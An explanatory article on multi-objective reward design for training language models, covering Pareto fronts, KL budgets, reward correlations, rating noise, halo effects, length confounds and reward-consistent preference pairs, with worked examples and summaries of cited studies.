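# How to tell whether the parts of a reward trade off against each other

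## What does it mean for two parts of a reward to trade off?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Because people want several things from a response, developers often score several qualities separately and add up the scores. Each of these qualities is a reward dimension. In everyday speech, two dimensions trade off when raising the score on one lowers the score on the other. That description fits several different situations, and a measurement that detects one of them can miss the others.

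Suppose a user writes, "My neighbor's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" The table lists four responses a model might give, with invented scores from 0 to 10. Higher is always better, so a high concision score means a short answer.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Concision | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friendly page of advice on talking to the neighbor, keeping a noise diary and calling the city | 9 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7.0 |
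| B: the main points of that advice in two plain sentences | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| C: brief instructions for slipping the dog a sedative | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5.0 |
| D: "I can't help with that." | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 5.5 |

Real training runs use other lists of dimensions. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and scored correctness, length and output format. Their length reward rose with the number of words of reasoning, up to 512, so you can't tell from a dimension's name whether more or less of it is rewarded.

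### How the scores train the model

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose it currently gives each of the four responses a 25% chance. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training. Some scores come from a simple rule, such as a word count. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict the score that people or a judge would give. Reward models make mistakes, so two scores may conflict because of a scoring error even when the qualities they are meant to measure do not.

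Training needs a single number per rollout. Combining several rewards into one is called scalarization, and it is usually done with a weighted sum. The last column of the table is a weighted sum with a weight of one quarter on each dimension.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. In the version for several rewards that Xu and colleagues write out, each rollout has the advantage

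advantage = (R − mean of R over the group) / s

where R is the rollout's combined score and s is a measure of the spread within the group. The four combined scores above average 6.25. Before the division by s, A therefore has an advantage of +0.75, B of +1.25, C of −1.25 and D of −0.75. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with a clipping rule that holds back large changes. A gains probability in spite of its concision score of 2, because the update depends only on the total. (Some methods normalize each reward before adding them, which changes the totals.)

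Developers also limit how far training may move the policy from its starting point. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy q and a starting policy p, it is the sum over responses of q × log(q/p), which is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they differ more. A KL budget is an upper limit on this divergence. Many developers instead subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyze a training step in which the new policy maximizes the expected combined score minus KL/η, where η is the step size. The solution is to multiply each response's probability under p by exp(η × its combined score), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

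J_i(policy) is the expected value of reward i, meaning the average score on dimension i over a set of prompts and the responses the policy samples for them. For the policy that picks among the four responses at random, J_help is 5.75, J_harmless is 7, J_concision is 7 and J_tone is 5.25.

### Conflict, harmony and independence

The terms for how goals relate come from multi-objective optimization, the study of problems such as planning delivery routes that are both cheap and fast. In *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, Purshouse and Fleming (2003) say that two objectives conflict when changing a solution improves one and worsens the other, and harmonize when the change improves both. They add that the same two objectives can both conflict and harmonize within one problem.

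In *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues restate Purshouse and Fleming's formal definition, which compares pairs of solutions. A pair is evidence of conflict if one solution is better on objective i and the other is better on objective j. It is evidence of harmony if the same solution is better on both. If every pair in the region under study shows conflict, the conflict is total, and likewise for harmony.

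The four responses make six pairs. Helpfulness and concision conflict on all six, since the more helpful response is always the less concise one. Helpfulness and tone agree on five pairs and conflict on B against C. Helpfulness and harmlessness agree on one pair (A against C) and conflict on two. The other three pairs are ties on harmlessness, since A, B and D are equally harmless. The common statement that helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness is therefore true of some pairs in this table and false of others.

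Independence is a stronger condition than a mixture of the two. Ming, Wang and Zhang (2020) extend these definitions from objectives to constraints in *Investigating Constraint Relationship in Evolutionary Many-Constraint Optimization*. They call two constraints independent when adjusting one never affects the other. In their example, one function depends only on x1 and the other only on x2, so a solver can treat them separately. Few pairs of rewards on a piece of text can strictly meet that standard, since most edits affect several qualities at once.

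The absence of an overall pattern is much weaker evidence. Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, plot two objectives that look independent across the whole range because they conflict in the lower half and harmonize in the upper half, and the two halves cancel. The same paper scores 19 solutions on three objectives. No two objectives are strongly correlated, yet no solution scores above 50 on all three, which studying the objectives in pairs would not reveal. Similarly, a model could manage any two of helpfulness, concision and warmth but never all three together.

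### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates are Pareto-optimal, and their scores form the Pareto front. The definition works for single responses and for whole policies. Take five policies that some model could reach, with their expected rewards:

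| Policy | J_help | J_concision | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5.0 | 8.5 | none |
| P2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | none |
| P3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | P2 |
| P4 | 7.5 | 5.0 | none |
| P5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | P4 |

If these five are the only options, the front consists of P1, P2 and P4. Any move along the front that increases helpfulness reduces concision. P3 lies below the front, and a developer can improve both rewards by moving from P3 to P2. P4 dominates P5 because they score the same on helpfulness and P4 scores higher on concision.

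Suppose a training run starts at P3 and ends at P4, so helpfulness rises by 1.5 and concision falls by 1. This is interference, an observed fall in one reward during joint training while another rises. The loss of concision was avoidable because P2 was also achievable.

When two objectives are in total conflict, no option dominates any other, so every option is Pareto-optimal. *On the Problem Characteristics of Multi-objective Pseudo-Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis* (2025) gives the test problem OneMinMax as an example, where the two goals are to maximize the number of ones and the number of zeros in the same string of bits. The paper remarks that total conflict is not very realistic.

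Dominance also defines precisely when a reward adds nothing. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, call an objective redundant if removing it leaves the set of Pareto-optimal solutions unchanged. Brockhoff and Zitzler, in *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2009), extended the notion of conflict from single objectives to sets of them. As Chugh and colleagues explain it, two sets do not conflict if they give the same dominance relations between solutions. A developer can then look for the smallest set of objectives that preserves the original relations, either exactly or within a tolerated error δ.

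A redundant reward can still matter in training, because dominance depends only on the order of scores, while a weighted sum depends on their sizes. In the dog example, no response dominates another on all four dimensions. Without concision, A dominates the other three, so concision is not redundant. Without harmlessness, still no response dominates another, so harmlessness is redundant among these four responses. Yet if a developer left harmlessness out of the weighted sum, response C would score above the group's average, and training would make the sedative instructions more likely.

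The reverse mistake is adding a score that repeats others. According to a theorem in *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018), adding an objective that is a non-decreasing function of two conflicting ones doesn't change which solutions are Pareto-optimal. An "overall quality" score that averages helpfulness and concision is such a function, so adding it doesn't change which responses are Pareto-optimal. In a weighted sum, however, it gives extra weight to both helpfulness and concision.

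### Four levels of opposition

Two parts of a reward oppose each other in the weakest sense when they rank two responses in opposite orders. For example, response A might score higher than B on helpfulness but lower on concision. Almost any two different rewards will rank some pair in opposite orders, and this doesn't show whether a third response would score higher than both A and B on both parts.

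A stronger claim is that no possible response to a given prompt scores high on both rewards. For example, if a user asks for a working recipe for a nerve agent, a complete answer is harmful and a refusal is unhelpful. The dog question is different, because B scores 6 for helpfulness and 9 for concision, and a better writer might score 9 on both. A handful of rollouts can't confirm the stronger claim, because it also covers responses that nobody has sampled. The claim also needs a threshold for "high".

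Parts of a reward can also conflict locally, which happens when the next training step on the combined reward lowers one of its dimensions. For example, with η = 0.16, the step that Lu and Jiang analyze moves the probabilities of the four dog responses from 25% each to about 28% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 22% for D. J_help rises from 5.75 to about 5.94, and harmlessness and tone also rise. But J_concision falls from 7 to about 6.87, as the long response A becomes more likely and the very short refusal D becomes less likely.

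If training continues, however, J_concision falls to about 6.6 after about five such steps, is back above 7 after eleven, and then climbs toward 9 as response B displaces the others. A policy that always gives response B beats the starting policy on all four dimensions, so the early fall in concision came from the path training took, and moving directly toward B would have avoided it. Lu and Jiang note more generally that a reward that improves early in training can degrade later, or the reverse, even when the objectives do not conflict on the global Pareto front.

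The last kind of opposition is a Pareto front that slopes downward. Here we compare the best policies the model can reach. If the policy can only choose among the four dog responses, "always B" and "always A" both lie on the front for helpfulness and concision. Going from B to A raises J_help from 6 to 9 but cuts J_concision from 9 to 2, and no mixture of the four responses improves on B's helpfulness without losing some concision.

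### Which of these is a genuine trade-off?

Only the downward-sloping front is a trade-off. In the other three cases, a policy that improves both rewards may still exist, so a developer who accepts a loss in one reward to gain in the other may be accepting a loss they could have avoided. From a point on the front, no policy improves both rewards, so the developer can only choose which point they prefer, and setting the weights in the sum is one way to do that.

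Whether two parts of a reward genuinely trade off therefore depends on what is achievable. The same is true of redundancy in the older literature. *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (2025) notes that which objectives are nonessential generally depends on the feasible set, the solutions that the constraints allow. For a language model, the feasible set depends on the model, the prompts and the KL budget.

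A more capable model can write responses that a weaker one cannot. If it can answer the dog question with 9 for helpfulness and 9 for concision, most of the exchange between A and B disappears. Lu and Jiang trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tried ten ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the ten improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same training procedure, eight of the ten improved all three. The second result proves that Qwen3 did not start on its front for these rewards. The first is weaker evidence, because a run that loses accuracy may simply have missed a better policy. (Estimating the front itself takes many trained models.)

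Whether two parts of a reward trade off depends on the prompts, because J_i is an average over them. On a set of cooking questions, helpfulness and harmlessness may hardly conflict. If requests for weapons are added, the front slopes, so a gain in one average along it means a loss in the other, even though the model and both rewards are the same.

The KL budget can also create a trade-off between unrelated rewards. Suppose that tone is 1 if a response opens with a greeting and 0 otherwise, and that concision is 1 if the rest of the response is under 100 words and 0 otherwise. The starting policy does each independently with probability 0.5. Always greeting requires a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Always being short requires the same, so doing both requires about 1.39. With a budget of 0.69, the policy can average 1 on tone and 0.5 on concision, or the reverse, or about 0.89 on each,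 but not 1 on both. The front slopes downward because both changes draw on the same budget, even though the two choices are independent. With a budget of 1.39, the policy can score 1 on both rewards, so the front shrinks to a single point and the trade-off disappears.

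## What do correlations between reward scores show?

Correlating two rewards takes much less work than estimating a Pareto front, because it requires only a set of responses scored by both rewards. Researchers therefore often do it first, and some treat a negative correlation as a measure of conflict.

The Pearson correlation between rewards x and y is

r = average of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

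Pearson's correlation runs from −1, when all the points lie on a falling straight line, to +1, when they lie on a rising one. For the four answers to the dog question, helpfulness and concision have a correlation of about −0.83. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula after replacing every score with its rank. For the same four answers it is exactly −1, because their order by helpfulness is the reverse of their order by concision. Rank correlation suits reward models because their scores have no natural unit, and stretching the scale, even unevenly, doesn't change the ranks.

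Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, sampled responses from a model before any reward training and scored them with pairs of reward models. Harmlessness and helpfulness had a rank correlation of about −0.65 on two sets of dialogue prompts. The correlations were −0.35 and −0.43 for humor and helpfulness, and about −0.19 for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. Lee and colleagues conclude that improving one dialogue reward usually lowers the other, while the summary rewards barely conflict. Their training results give some support to this. When they paired faithfulness with a different quality model, where the correlation was also about −0.19, even separate policies trained with different weights ended up with similar scores. But the harmlessness model for one of the dialogue sets also gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the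 health benefits of yogurt, and mistakes like this can account for part of a strong negative correlation.

Weak correlations are even harder to interpret. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), a paper on image generators, presents a table of Pearson correlations between five rewards as direct evidence of "reward conflict". The table includes a correlation of 0.13 between human preference and CLIP, an automatic score. But two unrelated rewards would also correlate weakly, and so would two very noisy measures of the same quality.

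### Why the sign doesn't settle the question

Suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The responses score (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) on two rewards. Each reward has a mean of 0.55 and their product has a mean of 0.10, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.55² = −0.2025. Dividing by each reward's variance, 0.2475, gives a correlation of about −0.82.

Yet the response that scores (1,1) is best on both rewards. A policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.3, from the starting policy. With a KL budget that large, the Pareto front is a single point and there is no trade-off. The rewards needn't conflict locally during training either. One step of the update that Lu and Jiang analyze, with η = 1 and the two rewards added, raises the probability of (1,1) from 0.10 to about 0.23 and both expected rewards from 0.55 to about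 0.62. How each reward changes in the next step depends on its covariance with the combined score. The correlation is negative because the policy rarely gives its best response, and a correlation weights responses by how often they occur.

Conversely, two rewards can trade off even when their scores are uncorrelated. Suppose the scores of the possible responses are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 centered on (0,0). For every response at (x, y) there is another at (−x, y), so the products cancel and the correlation is zero. The best responses lie on the arc from (0,1) to (1,0). Moving along it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) raises the first reward by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2, and no mixture of responses has an average score outside the disc. A KL budget shrinks the set of reachable averages to a smaller disc, but the rewards still trade off along the same part of its edge.

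Scores spread evenly along that arc alone would have a correlation of about −0.92. In the middle of the disc, however, both rewards have plenty of room to improve. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern for image rewards, which can rise together while the images are poor but conflict near the front. A correlation measured on early rollouts can therefore miss a trade-off that will appear once the policy improves.

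### Pooling prompts can reverse the correlation

Most datasets contain responses to many prompts, and some prompts are easier than others. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score (8,9) and (9,8), and two responses to a hard one score (2,3) and (3,2). The Pearson correlation is about +0.95 over all four responses but −1 within each prompt.

The pooled figure is positive because both rewards are high on the easy prompt and low on the hard one. The covariance over the whole set is 8.75, the sum of the covariance between the prompts' averages (+9) and the average covariance within a prompt (−0.25).

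GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. With equal weights, the two responses to the easy prompt tie at 17 and the two to the hard prompt tie at 5, so every advantage is zero. If a developer puts more weight on the first reward, training on either prompt will raise that reward and lower the second. A developer who had looked only at the correlation of +0.95 would have expected the two to rise together.

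Reward models add a further problem because developers often train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding any constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves this loss unchanged. The data therefore don't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's, but a pooled correlation depends on those relative levels.

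If two reward models both give higher scores to responses to some kinds of prompt, their scores can correlate across a dataset even if they rank every pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite orders. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, and estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores. In human ratings of the same responses, the share was about zero.

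To remove the effect of differences between prompts, an analyst can subtract each prompt's average for each reward from the scores and correlate what remains. Calculating a separate correlation for each prompt works badly when there are few responses per prompt. With only two responses that differ on both rewards, the correlation is always exactly +1 or −1.

Subtracting averages is right for a question about GRPO, but it can discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted a typical score for each prompt, the selected responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful on a scale from 0 to 4.

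### The same ratings in two datasets

The chip company Nvidia published two datasets in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and each of four other attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has 37,120 rated responses, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has 21,362. The table gives each attribute's Pearson correlation with helpfulness. It also gives the agreement between HelpSteer2 annotators at three stages of the work, measured by a weighted Cohen's κ. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences most.

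| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | κ at first | κ after improvements | κ in final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A concision reward that reversed the verbosity scale would correlate with helpfulness at −0.26 in the first dataset, which looks like a mild conflict, and at −0.06 in the second, which looks like near-independence. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was stronger in the second dataset, where adding the two in a weighted sum comes close to counting one quality twice.

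Almost everything about the data changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks, many with long reference texts, and a single model wrote all the responses. HelpSteer2 drew most of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its responses came from several generations of models and from human writers. The average response grew from 497 characters to 1,493. For HelpSteer, only one person rated each response, and responses were rated separately. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each response, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

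Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation for coherence to the stronger models. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, and an attribute that hardly varies can't account for much of the variation in helpfulness. The correlation for verbosity also fell, and they take this as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. That may be right, but the prompts and responses also changed, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. When answers are very short, a longer one may well contain something the user needs, but this becomes less likely as answers get longer.

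The correlations also pool responses to all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variance in human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and 2% or less in HelpSteer2. Differences in prompt difficulty could therefore have affected the HelpSteer correlation (0.26) more than the HelpSteer2 correlation (0.06).

Some of the increase in agreement (κ) comes from leaving out disputed cases. Nvidia's data vendor clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, but it also collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed best. Wang and colleagues then dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

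### Noise makes correlations too small

Random errors in ratings pull a correlation toward zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. If the errors in two scores are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of an average of three HelpSteer2 ratings at 0.73. If two rewards each had that reliability and a true correlation of −0.50, their observed correlation would be −0.50 × 0.73, or about −0.37. With single ratings, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies a reliability of about 0.47, and the observed correlation would shrink to about −0.24.

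AI judges are noisy as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judgments 50 times per question and found reliabilities from 0.58 to 0.77. If two rewards each had a reliability of 0.58, a true correlation of −0.50 between them would appear as −0.29. Averaging repeated judgments reduces this kind of error.

Attenuation can't explain why the correlation for verbosity fell between the two Nvidia datasets. Averaging three ratings should have made the second dataset less noisy, which on its own would have moved the correlation away from zero.

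Analysts sometimes divide an observed correlation by the square root in the formula to recover the true one. This corrects for random error but not for a score that measures the wrong thing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared an AI judge with two panels of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. A correlation between "relevance" and "fluency" could likewise depend on which panel supplied the ratings.

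### How many responses are enough?

Small correlations take a lot of data to detect. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r to z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent responses. With 100 responses, an observed correlation of −0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to +0.10, so the data are consistent with either a moderate trade-off between the two scores or a slight tendency to rise together.

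An observed −0.1 passes the usual 5% test at about 385 responses. If the true correlation is −0.1, however, a sample of that size will miss it about half the time, because the observed value varies around the true one. An 80% chance of detecting it takes

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.1003)² + 3, or about 783 responses.

If both scores have a reliability of 0.73, the correlation to detect shrinks to −0.073 and the number rises to about 1,470.

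These numbers hold only if the responses are independent, and rollouts for the same prompt are not. Eight rollouts for each of 100 prompts make 800 responses, but subtracting the prompt averages leaves at most 700 independent differences. A safer way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole prompts many times and recompute the correlation each time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use this method for most of their intervals.

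With enough data, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.06, which is well outside the range of sampling error but corresponds to only 0.4% of the variance in helpfulness.

### The halo effect

The formula for attenuation assumes that the errors in two scores are unrelated, but they are often related when the same judge gives both scores. A person who likes a response overall tends to rate all of its qualities higher, which psychologists call the halo effect.

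A halo effect can hide a conflict completely. Suppose that true helpfulness and true concision each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.5. If a judge adds the same general impression, with a variance of 0.5, to both scores, the covariance between the scores becomes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If the impression has a variance of 1, the scores correlate at +0.25 even though the qualities conflict.

AI judges have similar problems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that they often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model rate business models and added a line naming a backer. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the business models were the same.

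It is less clear whether AI judges are worse than people in this respect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. The average correlation between a judge's scores for different skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. Good writers tend to do well on all five skills, so these correlations don't prove a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26, which at first seemed to be higher than for trained human raters.

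But the human figures came from different essays with a different scoring guide. When Sunkavalli had the AI judges score two of those English sets, their median halo was 0.19 on the first and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Even these numbers depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. When Sunkavalli fitted it to the human ratings alone, the same raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

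The evidence was clearer for asking about each skill in a separate call, which roughly halved the median halo among six inexpensive judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. Five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time for this reason. Anyone who relies on a correlation between two AI-judged rewards can rescore a sample in separate calls and check whether the correlation changes. A halo may remain even then, because a judge can form the same overall impression in each call.

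### Length as a common cause

Two rewards can also correlate because some third feature affects both, and length is an obvious candidate. The partial correlation removes the straight-line effect of a third variable z:

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose scores for helpfulness and accuracy correlate at 0.3, and their correlations with length are 0.7 and 0.6. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for length is 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.6) = −0.12, and the partial correlation is about −0.21. Among responses of equal length, the more helpful ones tend to be slightly less accurate, although the two scores rise together overall.

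Whether to control for length depends on the question. If the judge scores answers higher just for being long, controlling for length brings the correlation between the scores closer to the correlation between the qualities they are meant to measure. But a policy can still write longer responses during training, which may raise both scores. If a concision reward is only a word count, controlling for length removes all of its variation, so no correlation can be calculated.

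The length of an AI judge's reasoning can also affect its scores. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) used partial correlations to study an AI judge that rated automatically written test questions. Harder questions tended to be longer and led to longer analyses by the judge, and longer analyses were correlated with lower faithfulness ratings. The paper attributes the apparent effects of difficulty and question length on these ratings to the length of the analyses.

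Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how 12 visible features of a response, such as its length, its use of lists and its similarity to the prompt, relate to people's ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses only within the same conversation, so the prompt and the person were the same, and adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

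Length had the strongest association with ratings. Other features being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase went with 3.69 more points for similarity to the prompt, 1.93 more for lists and headings, and 2.14 fewer for the language of refusals and AI disclaimers. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings.

Participants also rated their preferred answer on qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Compared with the alternatives, longer answers seemed more factual and to cover more viewpoints, with a standardized coefficient of 0.09 for each. Answers with more lists seemed more helpful (0.07) and more creative (0.06). Answers with more refusal language seemed less creative (−0.06) and less helpful (−0.05). The density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues had chosen as a sign of informative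 text, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality (0.01).

Length could thus make perceived factuality and perceived breadth correlate, but its links to both are weak. The coefficients were larger when the analysis used each answer's own length, but still only 0.16 and 0.15. If length were the only shared cause, the two perceptions would correlate at about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.15). The true effect may be larger, because people rated these qualities only for the answer they had chosen, and most of those ratings were near the top of the scale.

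The correlations were very different when scores were averaged for each model. Across the 21 models, the seven perceived qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92 with one another, so models that seemed strong on one quality seemed strong on nearly all. This could be because some models were better overall or because of a halo effect. The pattern provides little evidence about whether any one of those models could become more creative without becoming less factual.

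People also differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 between participants. If the weights are normally distributed, about one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, so their ratings would correlate negatively with length.

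## Can conflict be read from single responses and preference pairs?

A correlation summarizes how two rewards vary together across many responses. Some training methods instead label each training example as conflicting or not, so they can drop or reweight the examples on which the rewards disagree.

Researchers apply such labels to both preference pairs and single rollouts. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or a reward model has chosen. As in Purshouse and Fleming's definition, the pair conflicts if one reward is higher for the first response and another is higher for the second.

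The share of conflicting pairs can be converted into a rank correlation. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ, an alternative to Spearman's correlation, equals 1 minus twice that share. Two unrelated rewards therefore conflict on half of all pairs. If 60% of pairs conflict, τ is −0.2, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.31 for normally distributed scores.

### Pairs in which one response wins on every reward

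Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a preference pair reward-consistent if

r_j(chosen) > r_j(rejected) for every reward dimension j.

Their example has three answers to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. The first answer explains the legal and genetic reasons against it and scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. The second is vaguer and scores 0.5 and 0.8. The third is little more than a "no" and scores 0.4 and 1.0. The first beats the second on both rewards, so that pair is consistent. Any pair with the third answer is inconsistent, because the third is the most harmless and the least helpful.

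Their argument for using consistent pairs concerns extensions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without sampling rollouts. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, minus the same amount for the rejected one. DPO minimizes −log σ(βd), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, so it pushes d upward. MODPO, a version for two rewards, replaces βd with

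z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

in the notation of Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* Here w is the weight on the first reward, which determined the chosen response, and m is the chosen response's lead on the second reward.

The second reward changes the size of the gradient for a pair but not its direction. The size is proportional to 1 − σ(z). At the start of training d is zero, so with w = 0.5 this factor is 0.73 if m = +1, 0.50 if m = 0 and 0.27 if m = −1. A conflicting pair (m = −1) still pushes the policy toward the chosen response, but about half as strongly as a pair that ties on the second reward.

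Xu, Tong and colleagues derive a lemma from this. Let G be the gradient for the first reward alone and ΔG the change from adding the second. A pair is reward-consistent if and only if the dot product of G and ΔG is at least zero. A tie on the second reward is an exception, since it makes ΔG zero but doesn't meet the definition of reward-consistent. The lemma covers only methods that add the second reward as a margin in this way, and only one pair at a time. It doesn't guarantee that training on consistent pairs improves both rewards overall, because a step that favors one response also changes the probabilities of others.

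Xu, Tong and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 fail the test for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward Consistency* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, reported that the chosen response failed to beat the rejected one on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. If the chosen response is always the more helpful one, two unrelated rewards would give 50%, which falls between the two figures. The 60% may include pairs on which a helpfulness model disagreed with the human choice, and ties count as failures in both figures. Neither figure is good evidence that the two rewards conflict.

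Their training experiment is more informative. They trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 instead, but the results match their other UltraFeedback runs.) The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the model's answers to ordinary instructions more helpful than those of the model before any preference training.

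| Pairs used to train helpfulness | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |

The labels separated pairs with different effects. The inconsistent pairs produced the largest gain in helpfulness and the largest loss of harmlessness, while the consistent pairs produced little of either. Xu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the consistent set may have produced a smaller gain in helpfulness because it was smaller than the full dataset, but the inconsistent set was also smaller than the full dataset and produced the largest gain.

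The way harmlessness was scored could explain part of the result. The scores came from the starting model itself and measured how far its harmlessness training had shifted probability toward each response. In the consistent pairs, that training had therefore already favored the chosen response. More training on these pairs might change the model's behavior little, whether or not the scores measured harmlessness well.

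### Finding consistent pairs by sampling

To get more consistent pairs, Xu, Tong and colleagues sample eight new responses to each prompt and score them along with the two original ones. They discard every inconsistent pair and keep the remaining pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. When they train several rewards at once, they use the gap in the weighted sum instead.

With the new pairs from UltraFeedback, the harmless rate was 84.4% and the win rate 71.1%, so most of the lost harmlessness returned while helpfulness fell by about one point. On HelpSteer2, the harmless rate rose from 71.2% with the original pairs to 84.2% with the new ones, and the win rate rose from 60.2% to 62.9%. At least some of the original loss of harmlessness was therefore interference that better data could avoid, unless the new model also moved much further from its starting point.

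The consistency test caused only part of this. Choosing HelpSteer2 pairs from the same samples without requiring consistency gave a harmless rate of 70.0% and a win rate of 69.6%. So sampling new responses raised helpfulness by about nine points, and the consistency test then lowered it by about seven while raising harmlessness by 14.

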